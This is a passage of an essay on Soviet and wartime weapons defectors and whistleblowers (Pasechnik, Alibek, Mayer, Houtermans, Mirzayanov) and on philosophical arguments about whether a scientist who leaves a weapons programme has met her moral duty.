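Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit some Biopreparat sites. They chose four institutes that Pasechnik had known well and visited them in January 1991. By then, fifteen months had passed since his defection, and the two sides had spent much of 1990 negotiating how long the visits would last and what the experts could record. Soviet officials used the time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories.

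At Obolensk, officials refused to let the visitors into the plague laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules forbade it. Davis described entering a dark steel chamber there and asking for a light. His hosts said the bulb or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed him a small torch, one of the Soviet staff seized his hand and would not let go. The inner door had heavy dents, which the hosts blamed on workmen who had used a hammer to fit it. Davis thought germ-bomb tests had caused the dents.

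At Koltsovo in Siberia, technicians admitted to researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, staff told the visitors that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines ground salt.

Pasechnik's information made these explanations much less convincing, because the experts knew which buildings to ask to see and what the equipment was probably for. But they still could not make anyone tell them the truth, and they had no power to examine documents and little freedom to take samples. They left more suspicious than when they arrived, but the Soviet government conceded nothing.

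In return, the Soviet government asked to see four American sites, and in December 1991 it sent a team that included Alibekov.

### Kanatjan Alibekov

Alibekov was a doctor and an army colonel who had run an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. From 1988 he was first deputy chief of Biopreparat, its second-highest post, and he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek, 1999, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). By his own account, he took the Foreign Ministry the false reply to the 1990 protest, and an official there said he knew none of it was true.

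He had believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same work. Leitenberg describes how American intelligence used a double agent to tell Soviet officials, falsely, that the American programme was continuing in secret after President Nixon had ended it in 1969. The operation stopped in 1971, and Leitenberg found no sign that it had influenced the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

In December 1991 Alibekov saw derelict storage bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers at the American sites. Soviet officials claimed these proved that the United States was keeping its old programme in reserve, but he concluded the opposite. He told The Independent that this was when he realised he had given 17 years to work he should have refused. He resigned from the army and Biopreparat in early 1992 and returned to his native Kazakhstan, hoping for citizenship and a job. Its new government turned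 out to be interested in biological weapons too. That autumn he left for the United States with his family.

If Alibekov's account is true, Pasechnik's disclosure helped bring about the second defection, Alibekov's own. The disclosure led to the protests, which led to the visits to Soviet institutes. In return, the Soviet government demanded the American tour that changed Alibekov's mind. This account depends on his memory, but the dates fit.

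Alibek, who had been a senior figure in Biopreparat, confirmed that it was a weapons network. According to Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), he told American officials about plans to make anthrax on an industrial scale and about smallpox production, and estimated that some 70,000 people had worked on biological weapons in all the ministries involved. Pasechnik had put Biopreparat's own staff at 25,000, lower than either figure Alibek gave for it. Their accounts support each other because the men arrived separately and talked to different governments, but both had worked for the same organisation and would have the same gaps in their knowledge. A third Biopreparat scientist, Sergei Popov, left for Britain in 1992 and later spoke publicly about his work on genetically engineered pathogens.

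Alibek published *Biohazard*, a memoir written with the journalist Stephen Handelman, in 1999. Specialists dispute parts of what he said, but nothing suggests that he invented his main story, as some defectors from other countries did.

The most serious dispute is over missiles. Alibek claimed in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that Soviet planners had meant to attack large American cities. Davis, in his own Frontline interview, also accepted that the Soviet Union could put germs on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. He could document only spray tanks for medium-range bombers and bombs that scattered bomblets, neither of which could have reached the United States apart from Alaska. The missile claim is also reportedly missing from the records of Alibek's debriefing.

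Leitenberg has the better case on the warhead. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) explains that missiles and targets were matters for the military, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about them. The managers heard about such things from military scientists they worked or socialised with. But the military's files are still secret, so nobody can rule the warhead out.

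Philip Russell, a retired American general and physician who worked on defences against smallpox, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek had solid first-hand knowledge of Soviet anthrax production. On other subjects, including genetically engineered smallpox, Russell came to think him "more fanciful than precise". Russell's doubt about smallpox concerns the genetic engineering, since the 1991 visitors found evidence of smallpox research at Koltsovo. In both disputes, Alibek is most reliable on the work he ran himself.

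### The Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992 and banned it by decree in April. In August the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of it were continuing, probably without Yeltsin's knowledge. In the letter, a copy of which Urban obtained, they alleged that scientists were preparing to mass-produce a strain of plague that resisted sixteen antibiotics. Kelly writes that the ministers' information came from another defector and concerned Pasechnik's old institute.

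Pasechnik had said that the attempt to make antibiotic-resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left. If the 1992 allegation was right, the institute got further without him than it had under his direction. His successor as director had been in charge of its explosive test chamber, and was a good enough replacement that Pasechnik's leaving, by itself, probably took little from the programme. What he achieved came from telling others what he knew.

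Russia, Britain and the United States issued the Trilateral Statement, also called the Trilateral Agreement, on 14 September 1992. Alibek had not yet left for America, so his disclosures played no part in it. Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research and agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. A working group was to arrange visits to Russia's military sites on a reciprocal basis.

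In November 1992 Russian academics held an inquiry at Pasechnik's old institute, with British and American observers, who ended up asking the questions. The inquiry found nothing improper, but the work the observers saw continuing there deeply frustrated them.

In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. At the first three sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large-scale production in bomb-resistant buildings and space for lines to fill weapons. But each round of visits allowed only four sites, and Russian officials defined a site by its legal ownership, so the inspectors could not enter a neighbouring building that belonged to another organisation unless they gave up one of their other visits.

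Russian teams in turn visited companies in the West. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to persuade it personally to let them in. The principle of reciprocal visits, which had sent Alibek to America, now created difficulties for the governments that had asked for inspections.

The military sites never opened to outsiders. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators dragged out the talks from 1993 until their end in 1996. He found the Defence Ministry's three main biological laboratories still closed in 2014, and in 2016 Zilinskas described the military institutes as closed. By then senior Russian officials were again claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

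All the scientists who became known for describing the programme came from Biopreparat, and nobody from the military side has spoken truthfully in public, as Zilinskas noted in 2006. The inspectors got into Biopreparat, which had produced defectors, but not into the military laboratories. Russia might have kept those laboratories closed even if military scientists had spoken out, but Western governments had much less inside knowledge with which to contradict what Russia said about them.

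### What the defectors caused and what the collapse caused

The obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* reports that Alibek told American interviewers that Pasechnik's revelations had prompted Gorbachev to end the programme. The Soviet papers do not support so strong a claim. The Politburo was already discussing the programme in November 1986, three years before Pasechnik left, and considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else. Zilinskas reports that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the programme back gradually, after which Biopreparat's funding fell.

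Officials apparently began destroying the stockpiles only in late 1989. Pasechnik's defection may have hurried them, since they now had to expect awkward questions and perhaps visitors. But Gorbachev did not close the programme and went on denying that it existed.

The 1990 protests relied on Pasechnik's information, and the inspectors chose their first four sites because of it, so both can be credited to him with some confidence. Kelly thinks the investigation could not have taken place in earlier times, so Gorbachev's reforms were also necessary. Western leaders held back because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Bush met him in Malta about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection and did not mention biological weapons.

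Russia's public admission in 1992 depended on both the information the West had gathered and the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev had denied everything for more than a year under steady Western pressure, while Yeltsin gave way within months of taking over. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced the admission from Yeltsin. Yeltsin had no need to defend Gorbachev's denials and wanted Western help, but without the defectors and the visits the Americans would have had much less evidence to confront him with.

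Most of the physical damage to Biopreparat came from the Soviet collapse, not from defectors. Yeltsin's government cut its budgets and stopped paying thousands of its scientists. Tucker reports that the Koltsovo centre lost about 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994, and that Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its people between 1990 and 1996. American and European programmes then paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. This gave Western scientists access to the laboratories, which was possible only because the institutes needed the money. Leitenberg credits these programmes with assuring outsiders that the former Biopreparat sites were doing legitimate work.

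Neither Britain nor the United States is known to have responded to the disclosures by making germ weapons, whereas the Allies had responded to warnings about a German atomic bomb by building their own. Both countries had given up germ weapons and belonged to the treaty, so they demanded inspections instead. The United States did expand its defensive research. In the late 1990s the CIA secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, as American journalists revealed in 2001. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations under the treaty. This was much less than an arms race, but it shows that a defector's information can lead even a treaty member towards work it would rather not declare.

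### How long the public waited

The British and American governments chose to settle the matter quietly. Rumours and accusations circulated after the Sverdlovsk deaths, but the public got official confirmation of the programme only in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik had described it to British intelligence.

Sources differ on when the British press first named Pasechnik. Urban's article in The Spectator of 23 January 1993 includes Pasechnik's first interview, and Urban wrote that the press had never mentioned his name before. Zilinskas, writing in 2006, gave the date as 1994 and cited a newspaper article from that year. He may have been right about newspapers, but The Spectator, a magazine, had already named Pasechnik in January 1993, about three years and three months after he defected.

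The public waited longer for Alibek's account. He arrived in the United States in autumn 1992, but detailed reports began to appear only in February 1998. *Defector details Soviet Germ project* (India Environment Portal, 1998) summarizes one, dated 25 February, about plans to prepare hundreds of tons of anthrax for a world war. Three months later he testified to Congress (Alibek, 1998, in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*).

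Secrecy may have helped secure the visits, since Gorbachev could agree to them without admitting anything to his public or his generals. It also protected Pasechnik's family while they were still in the Soviet Union. But it let Soviet leaders deny the programme easily, and it kept the news from the programme's own staff. Davis suspected that some of the people he met in 1991 did not know the treaty existed. If the two governments had published the main facts in 1990, some Biopreparat scientists might have learned that their work was illegal, and a few might have refused to do it.

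### Were they refusing?

Pasechnik told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop the programme. He gave this explanation from his first interview on, though three years after leaving and under British protection. His later career supports it. He spent ten years at a public health laboratory in Wiltshire, then founded a company to find alternatives to antibiotics, with tuberculosis as its first target. His departure was probably a refusal from the start, and an objection to the weapons themselves, since he did not yet know they were illegal. But he left after directing the work for years and understanding its purpose, and his own word is the only evidence that he tried to change it from inside.

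In *Biohazard*, Alibek admits that for a long time he saw no contradiction between making weapons and his oath as a doctor. By his account, he refused by resigning in early 1992, months before he defected. He first went to work for newly independent Kazakhstan, and left for America when its government also wanted weapons.

He resigned from a high post, which is evidence of conviction. But the state that had employed him had just disappeared, and the post might soon have been worth little to a Kazakh officer in Moscow. He explained himself to the public only in 1998, when he was working for an American research company and his standing depended partly on his story. By the test set out earlier, his departure was at least a partial refusal. It is impossible to tell from what he has said how far he would have acted on his conscience if the Soviet Union had survived.

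## Can a scientist warn the world without leaving?

A scientist can disclose without emigrating or defecting, though Pasechnik and Alibek told foreign governments about the Soviet programme only after leaving it. Hans Ferdinand Mayer wrote to the British from neutral Norway in 1939 and then went home to Germany. Fritz Houtermans stayed in Berlin in 1941 and gave his warning to a colleague who was emigrating. Vil Mirzayanov published his warning in Moscow newspapers.

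### Mayer and the Oslo Report

Mayer directed the research laboratory of Siemens & Halske, a German electrical company, and often travelled abroad for it. Hagenauer and Pabst (2014), in *Anpassung, Unbotmäßigkeit und Widerstand*, describe him as a patriotic conservative who wavered for years between loyalty to Germany and dislike of the Nazis. He visited the United States late in 1938, just after the November pogroms against German Jews, and the hostility he met there shook him. That winter he helped a Jewish girl leave Germany. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, he decided that Hitler must not win the war.

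Mayer reached Oslo on a business trip at the end of October and wrote anonymously to the British naval attaché, Hector Boyes. He offered information on German weapons research if the BBC would change the opening words of its German news broadcast. The BBC did so, and within days a parcel arrived at the embassy containing about seven typed pages, some sketches and an electronic tube meant for a proximity fuse, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target. Mayer then travelled on and returned to Germany.

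The most important pages concerned radar, which Britain was also developing in secret. Mayer explained how German coastal stations sent out short radio pulses and timed the echoes, and wrote that they had detected British bombers 120 kilometres out to sea. He said a second system, using a wavelength of 50 centimetres, was on its way. He also described rocket-driven gliders steered by radio, torpedoes that homed in on the noise of a ship's engines, and the test site at Peenemünde, where Germany later developed its V-2 rocket.

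He was equally clear about a device for measuring how far a bomber had flown. A ground station transmits a radio wave carrying a low tone, and the aircraft sends the tone back. The returning tone lags behind the original by a phase angle of 4π*fa*/*c*, where *f* is the tone's frequency, *a* the distance and *c* the speed of light. A tone of 150 cycles a second falls one full cycle behind at 1,000 kilometres, so it gives a rough but distinct reading for every shorter distance. A tone of 1,500 cycles gives a finer measurement but repeats its readings every 100 kilometres. If an aircraft is 340 kilometres away, the first tone shows that it is between 300 and 400 kilometres away, and the second shows that it is 40 kilometres past 300. The Luftwaffe began testing such a system in bombers in autumn 1940.

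Other items were badly wrong. Sterrenburg's *The Oslo Report 1939* compares the document with what historians now know about the weapons. Mayer opened by claiming that German factories were probably building 5,000 Ju 88 bombers a month. The air force had fewer than fifty that autumn, and Germany built only about 15,000 in the whole war. His second item misnamed Germany's first aircraft carrier, although the navy had launched it in front of photographers with its real name on the hull.

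In London a colleague handed the package to R. V. Jones, a young physicist newly in charge of scientific intelligence, and called it "a present". *Who was the Oslo person?* prints Jones's recollection. He took the document seriously, but most of the others who saw it suspected a German deception, partly because they thought no one person could know so much about the projects of three armed services. Sterrenburg thinks these doubters had better reasons than Jones's memoir *Most Secret War* (1978) suggests, because it mentions the accurate items and leaves out the absurd ones. He also thinks the radar pages should have settled the question, because no government would reveal that it had working radar just to make a hoax convincing. He is right about both, but the officials who could judge the military items saw the mistakes, and few of them knew enough about radio to see the value of the rest.

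If Mayer had been in London, the British could have asked him about the bombers, and he could have explained that he was repeating what he had heard. He tried to stay in contact with an English friend, Henry Cobden Turner, through a Danish colleague, but this ended when Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940.

Daniel Smith, in the Military Intelligence Museum's *1939*, credits the document with helping the British to develop Window, the strips of foil that blinded German radar from 1943. Sterrenburg argues that little would have changed even if the British had believed all of it immediately. To jam a radar or a guided weapon, they needed its frequency, which Mayer usually did not know. The first two navigation systems that German bombers used were also missing from the document. Sterrenburg's case is stronger on particular weapons. The document still helped the British, though much less than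 the museum suggests, because Jones learned from it what to look for. He relied on it in 1940 when he argued that Germany had radar, and he reread it during the war "to see what should be coming along next".

After his disclosure, Mayer went on working at Siemens, whose managers later described his armaments work as important. According to Hagenauer and Pabst, he tried to emigrate with his family through the American consulate in Berlin in October 1940, because he was torn between his country and his hope that Britain would win. The German authorities no longer allowed it.

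In 1943 the Gestapo arrested Mayer for denouncing Nazi crimes in the company canteen. He later learned that two colleagues had been writing down his remarks and passing them on. Managers had prevented his arrest several times before by pointing to his scientific value. After the arrest they got him better conditions, and the authorities never put him on trial. He spent the rest of the war in concentration camps. The Gestapo never found out about the Oslo Report. If it had, he would probably have faced a death sentence. A military court sentenced the chemist Siegfried Hilpert to death for treason in 1941, though the authorities later commuted the sentence to imprisonment.

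Mayer wrote anonymously because he feared the Gestapo, but he kept his secret for decades after the war. Jones worked out who he was in the 1950s, after a chance meeting with Turner, and promised not to name him while he or his wife was alive. Hagenauer and Pabst point out that many West Germans disapproved of this kind of resistance because the enemy could use such information to kill German soldiers. Mayer told his family only in 1977 and died in 1980, and Jones named him in 1989. By then the public had lost interest, according to Rennert's *Der Oslo-Report* (2021), and the response was very small.

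### Houtermans and Reiche

Fritz Houtermans had more reason than most to know the danger of political trouble. A communist, he left Germany in 1933 and took a post in Kharkov, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1935. Stalin's secret police arrested him in 1937, interrogated him brutally and in 1940 handed him over to the Gestapo. The physicist Max von Laue helped to get him released, but Houtermans remained under suspicion and could not work at a university. He found a job at the private Berlin laboratory of the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, where he studied chain reactions in uranium.

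Fritz Reiche, a Jewish theoretical physicist who had lost his chair at Breslau, obtained permission in March 1941 to leave for the United States with his wife and son. Shortly before they left, Houtermans came to see him with a message for the physicists in America. Reiche told historians in 1962 that the message was that German scientists were working on a uranium bomb, that Heisenberg was trying to hold the work back but could not resist government pressure forever, and that the Americans should hurry.

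Reiche carried the message in his memory through Lisbon to New York and told Rudolf Ladenburg, a German-born physicist at Princeton who had helped many refugees. Ladenburg had him repeat it to a group that included Eugene Wigner, one of the Hungarians behind Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. In mid-April, about a month after the warning left a Berlin laboratory, Ladenburg wrote to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee. He passed on the substance without naming Houtermans or Reiche.

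No record shows that Briggs acted on Houtermans's message. His committee had moved slowly since 1939, and in the summer of 1941 he locked away the British reports showing that a bomb would work instead of sharing them with its members. The American programme sped up that autumn, after the British scientist Mark Oliphant came to the United States to press for action and other officials saw the British calculations. These included a method and an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. Houtermans's message contained neither. It confirmed a fear the émigrés already had and probably made some of them more anxious, but it's hard to find a decision that would have gone differently without it.

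The message was also misleading, though Reiche was not to blame. German physicists were studying uranium in 1941, but nobody had ordered a bomb, and officials rejected the idea in 1942. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg deliberately delayed the work. Houtermans was passing on his own impression of Heisenberg, who worked elsewhere, and no one in Princeton could ask Houtermans what he based it on. If the Americans had acted on his advice, they would have been racing a German bomb programme that was much less advanced than he implied.

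Like Mayer, Houtermans stayed at work. In August 1941 he finished a report explaining that a uranium reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could serve as an explosive. Other German scientists received the report, though he later said that he had tried to keep the finding from attracting attention. Whatever he intended, he had warned the Americans about a German bomb and then described one of the better ways to make one. He fulfilled the duty to warn about as well as he could, but he did not fulfill the duty to stop contributing.

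Reiche could act as messenger only because the German government was still driving Jews out. It banned their emigration in October 1941, seven months after he left. Until then, forced emigration had weakened the government's control of information, because every emigrant took some knowledge along.

### Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov joined the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons research, in Moscow, in 1965. In the late 1980s he headed a department that checked whether foreign spies could detect traces of the work outside the plants. By his account, he found poisons in the surrounding area at many times the safe level. He also knew that the institute was developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, while the Soviet government claimed to have stopped making chemical weapons and was negotiating a treaty to ban them.

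He first described this in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. The public took little notice, but the institute dismissed him a few months later. In September 1992 he tried again, writing with the chemist Lev Fyodorov in the weekly *Moscow News*, and also talked to an American reporter. Diplomats in Geneva had finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention only two weeks before. The two chemists revealed that the work existed and was continuing, but did not explain how to make the agents.

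The security ministry, which had replaced the KGB, arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 and charged him with revealing state secrets. It held him for eleven days, then released him but ordered him not to leave Moscow. His trial opened in January 1994. He refused to take part because it was secret, so the judge sent him back to jail for several weeks. In March the prosecutors dropped the case. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in the mid-1990s.

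A few years earlier no Soviet editor could have printed Mirzayanov's article. The Soviet Union abolished press censorship in 1990, and by 1992 Moscow had independent newspapers and foreign correspondents who could pick up their stories within a day. The prosecution was also awkward for the government. Yeltsin wanted Western money and goodwill, and Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, while his security ministry was prosecuting Mirzayanov for saying that the country had kept developing chemical weapons. American scientists and human rights groups campaigned for him, and American officials raised his case.

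The law also helped him. The prosecution relied on lists of state secrets that were secret too, and the constitution that Russians approved in December 1993 forbids courts to apply unpublished rules that affect people's rights. His lawyer could argue that nobody can break a rule he isn't allowed to read. It's hard to say how much this mattered compared with the foreign pressure, since both came at the same time.

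These conditions did not last. In 2004 a Russian court sentenced the arms researcher Igor Sutyagin to fifteen years for treason, although he said he had used only published sources.

Mirzayanov's disclosure informed the public at once, unlike Pasechnik's, but governments did little with it. The Convention bans any poison used as a weapon, but its lists of named chemicals, which determine what states must declare and open to routine inspection, did not include the new agents. More than twenty-five years passed before the member states added them in 2019, after someone had used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Russia has never admitted having the programme.

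### What leaving adds

The three cases differ most in how people could check the warning.

| | Risk | Speed | Credibility | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, 1939 | Probably death if discovered; he never was | Two months after the war began; days to reach London | Low with most officials; he was anonymous and made obvious mistakes | Guided one intelligence officer; little direct effect on weapons |
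| Houtermans, 1941 | Probably death for him, and danger for Reiche until he was out of Germany | About a month from Berlin to Washington | Fair with physicists who knew Reiche, but second-hand | No decision traceable to it |
| Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | Prison; he served a few weeks | Public within a day of the 1992 article, after decades inside | High; he was named, reporters could question him, and the state prosecuted him for revealing secrets | Public knowledge at once; treaty lists unchanged until 2019 |

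A scientist can disclose without leaving, and may even reach the public sooner than a defector whose hosts prefer to keep quiet. But officials can question someone who has left, for months if necessary, and she can correct their mistakes and her own. Pasechnik could help the British choose which institutes to visit. Mayer and Houtermans each had one chance to send a warning, and the recipients had to guess how much the sender knew. Mirzayanov avoided this problem by signing his name, which he could do only because punishment in Russia had become relatively mild.

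The prosecution made Mirzayanov's claims more believable, since a government does not normally charge someone with revealing invented secrets. If a state stays silent, or quietly stops its critic before he can publish, outsiders get no such confirmation.

### When travel and contacts are closed

A scientist who is refused permission to travel, or is under an exit ban, cannot do what Mayer did. One who needs approval for each trip, as Bloomberg described for Chinese AI researchers, may still be allowed to attend a foreign conference. She could in principle give her warning there and return, at the same risk that Mayer ran.

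Houtermans's route depends on somebody else leaving, so a scientist who is not free to move can use it, as Houtermans did when the Gestapo was already watching him. Many people still emigrate from China, so the route remains possible, but it shifts part of the danger to the messenger, who may have relatives at home and may not know how serious the information is. If officials watch whom she meets, even an innocent colleague who is going abroad could come under suspicion for meeting her. Reiche accepted the risk while travelling with his wife and son. She would have to make sure the messenger understood what he was agreeing to, and it would be reasonable for him to refuse.

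Surveillance matters less to a scientist who speaks openly, because she has nothing to hide once she has published. The main obstacles are censorship and the risk of arrest before she can publish. Mirzayanov had an editor willing to print his article and a public prosecutor who could be embarrassed. Where a scientist has neither, censors may remove her statement within hours and she may go to prison for years, though foreigners may still notice the arrest.

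Sometimes outsiders come to the scientist. In 1991, technicians at Koltsovo admitted to smallpox research without leaving the country or approaching a foreign government. They could do so only because an agreement let foreign experts enter the laboratory and talk to its staff. No treaty provides for such visits to AI companies.

A scientist can also wait until her government relaxes its controls, as Mirzayanov in effect did. Nobody in 1985 could have known that this would take only six years, and a warning about a fast-moving technology may be worthless by the time she can give it. If she cannot travel, has no messenger she is willing to endanger and lives under a censored press, she may have no promising way to warn anyone. She may still be able to stop contributing, by asking for other work or doing her own badly.

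## Is leaving enough to discharge the duty?

Several philosophers have argued that people who stop contributing to a wrong have done all that morality requires of them. If they are right, a scientist who emigrates and takes up other work has done her duty even if she never tells anybody why she left.

### Four arguments for non-participation

The American essayist Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay tax to a government that protected slavery and was at war with Mexico. In *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849) he wrote that nobody has to devote himself to ending even the most enormous wrong, but that everyone must at least "wash his hands of it" and stop giving it practical support. A man who wants to pursue other interests must first check that he isn't sitting on somebody else's shoulders while he does so. Applied to a scientist, the argument is:

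1. Nobody has a general duty to spend her life ending wrongs that other people commit.
2. Everybody has a duty not to support a wrong in practice.
3. A scientist who leaves a programme and stops helping it no longer supports it in practice.
4. Therefore a scientist who has left has done her duty and may turn to other things.

Thoreau left room for exceptions, because he denied only that people have a duty "as a matter of course" to devote themselves to eradicating a wrong. A scientist who spent ten years improving a weapon might have a duty that her neighbour lacks, because of her work on it. It is also doubtful that leaving ends her support, since the programme can keep using her earlier work.

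Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, asked what had set apart the few Germans who refused to take part in public life under the Nazis. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, written in 1964, she answered that they had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves afterwards. They refused to murder because they did not want to share the rest of their lives with a murderer, and they did not expect to change anything by it. She also rejected the excuse that officials had only obeyed. Children obey, she argued, but adults who carry out orders are supporting whoever gives them, since no leader can do anything without help. Her argument can be set out like this:

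1. An adult who works for a criminal government supports it, whatever she privately thinks.
2. She ends that support by withdrawing.
3. Beyond her own acts, she is responsible for the state of the world only if she has at least some political power.
4. People under totalitarian rule have no such power.
5. Therefore a person under totalitarian rule who withdraws has met her responsibility.

Arendt meant most of this to apply to totalitarian states, where almost every public job implicated the person who held it. The premise about power is the hardest for an emigrant to rely on. A physicist who retreats into private life in a police state may be unable to do more. Once she is in London and knows things the British government would like to know, she has some power, so Arendt's excuse fits her less well than it fits someone who refuses and stays.

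Bernard Williams described a chemist called George in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to find him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue anyway, and that if George says no, the post will probably go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the work along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer at all. His reasoning was roughly this:

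1. Each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and less so for what others do because we refused.
2. A person's deepest commitments are part of who she is, and a morality that made her drop them whenever the sums came out differently would destroy her integrity.
3. Therefore George may refuse, even if the research then goes faster.

Williams thought that consequences sometimes decide the matter. In a companion example, soldiers will kill twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will be spared. Williams supposed that Jim probably should shoot. A scientist who could prevent an attack by making a phone call therefore cannot rely on Williams to excuse her silence. George's position is also easier than hers because he has not yet done any of the work.

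In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Thomas Hill asked why anyone should protest against an injustice when there is no reasonable hope of ending it, preventing another or touching anyone's conscience, and when protesting may be dangerous. He thought that the protester dissociates herself from the people doing wrong, which has value even if nothing changes. For a scientist in a weapons programme the argument would run:

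1. Someone who stays in a group that is doing grave wrong, and never objects, aligns herself with it.
2. She can end that alignment by a clear act of dissociation.
3. It is good to end it even when the wrong continues.
4. Therefore leaving can be worthwhile even if the programme does not notice the loss.

Hill's argument is a good answer to people who call a lone resignation pointless, but it does not establish that leaving is enough. He was defending protest, and if everybody believes that a scientist moved abroad for the salary, she has withdrawn her labour but has hardly taken a stand. His argument therefore supports a silent departure less than an open one.

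### What leaving cancels

How far leaving discharges the duty depends on what made the scientist complicit. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz built his theory around cases in which no individual makes a difference. One is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned without any particular one of them. Under his Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally takes part in the wrong they do, whether or not her part makes a difference. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an online summary, the airmen therefore have a permanent moral connection with the firestorm, and owe regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany.

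In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) give more weight to causation. They think a person who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even if she shares none of the wrongdoers' aims. If one scientist helps to plan a nuclear bomb and another does a technical job on it purely for pay, both are complicit, though to different degrees. The degree depends partly on how close the contribution is to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether the contribution is reversible, and how central it is.

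Lepora and Goodin measure a contribution's centrality by considering the possible ways the wrong could come about and asking what share of them, weighted by probability, need that contribution. Suppose a chemist finds a way to stabilise a nerve agent. There is a 60 per cent chance that the programme will build the weapon with her method, a 30 per cent chance that it will succeed with a different one, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fail. The total chance of a weapon is 90 per cent, and 60 of those 90 points depend on her method, so its centrality is two-thirds. They use the probabilities as they appeared when she acted, so she doesn't become innocent if the programme later picks the other method.

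Their approach also weakens the excuse that somebody else would have done the work. A back-up assassin still contributes to a murder when her partner's shot kills the victim, because she would have mattered if his gun had jammed. Katz goes further and argues that buying from a company that does wrong contributes to the harm even when the purchase makes no difference to it.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their formula for blame:

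blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Here *R* is how responsible the person was, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was contributing to. *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of her contribution, and *S* is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Suppose a chemist spends six years on what she believes is a pesticide. *R* is zero for those years, so she bears no blame for them. She then learns that it is a weapon and works on it for two more years, partly out of fear. If *R* is now 0.5, *B* is 10, *C* is 0.2 and *S* is zero, her blame is 1. If she had stayed until her contribution reached 0.4, it would have been 2. The numbers are invented to illustrate that leaving stops her blame from rising but does not reduce it.

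Lepora and Goodin would also hold her responsible for some of what happens after she leaves. In their terms, a person who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is not one of the robbers, but she conspired in it and is complicit when the others carry it out. Under Kutz's principle she is probably less responsible, because she no longer takes part in what the group does. Lepora and Goodin's view suits scientific work better, because a scientist's contribution continues through her methods and students after she leaves, unlike a bomber crew's, which ends with the raid.

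Even the six innocent years may leave the chemist with a *reparative duty*, which is a duty to help undo a harm that one's own past work helped to create. This duty can exist without blame. A mechanic who discovers that the brakes he fitted last month are faulty is not to blame if he couldn't have known, but he ought to ring the customer. If the chemist has such a duty, leaving does not meet it, but working on antidotes or helping inspectors, for example, might.

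Silence can also contribute to a wrong. If criminals commit another crime because they know that a witness won't report them, the witness has helped them. A programme that depends on secrecy benefits in the same way when scientists leave and say nothing, though very little if outsiders already know about it. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) defends a broader view, on which a silent bystander can be complicit without having caused or intended the wrong. On that view, a scientist who leaves could be complicit just by keeping quiet about a flagrant wrong. That seems too harsh for someone whose family would suffer if she spoke, unless the danger counts as an excuse.

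### Joseph Rotblat

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work with James Chadwick. He went back to Warsaw that August for his wife, but she was too ill to travel. He left two days before the German invasion and never saw her again. He feared a German atomic bomb and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, his experiments at Liverpool contributed to the 1941 British report that helped convince the Americans to go ahead with a bomb.

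Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. That March, by his account, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In November Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, Germany was not working on a bomb, and Rotblat immediately asked to leave.

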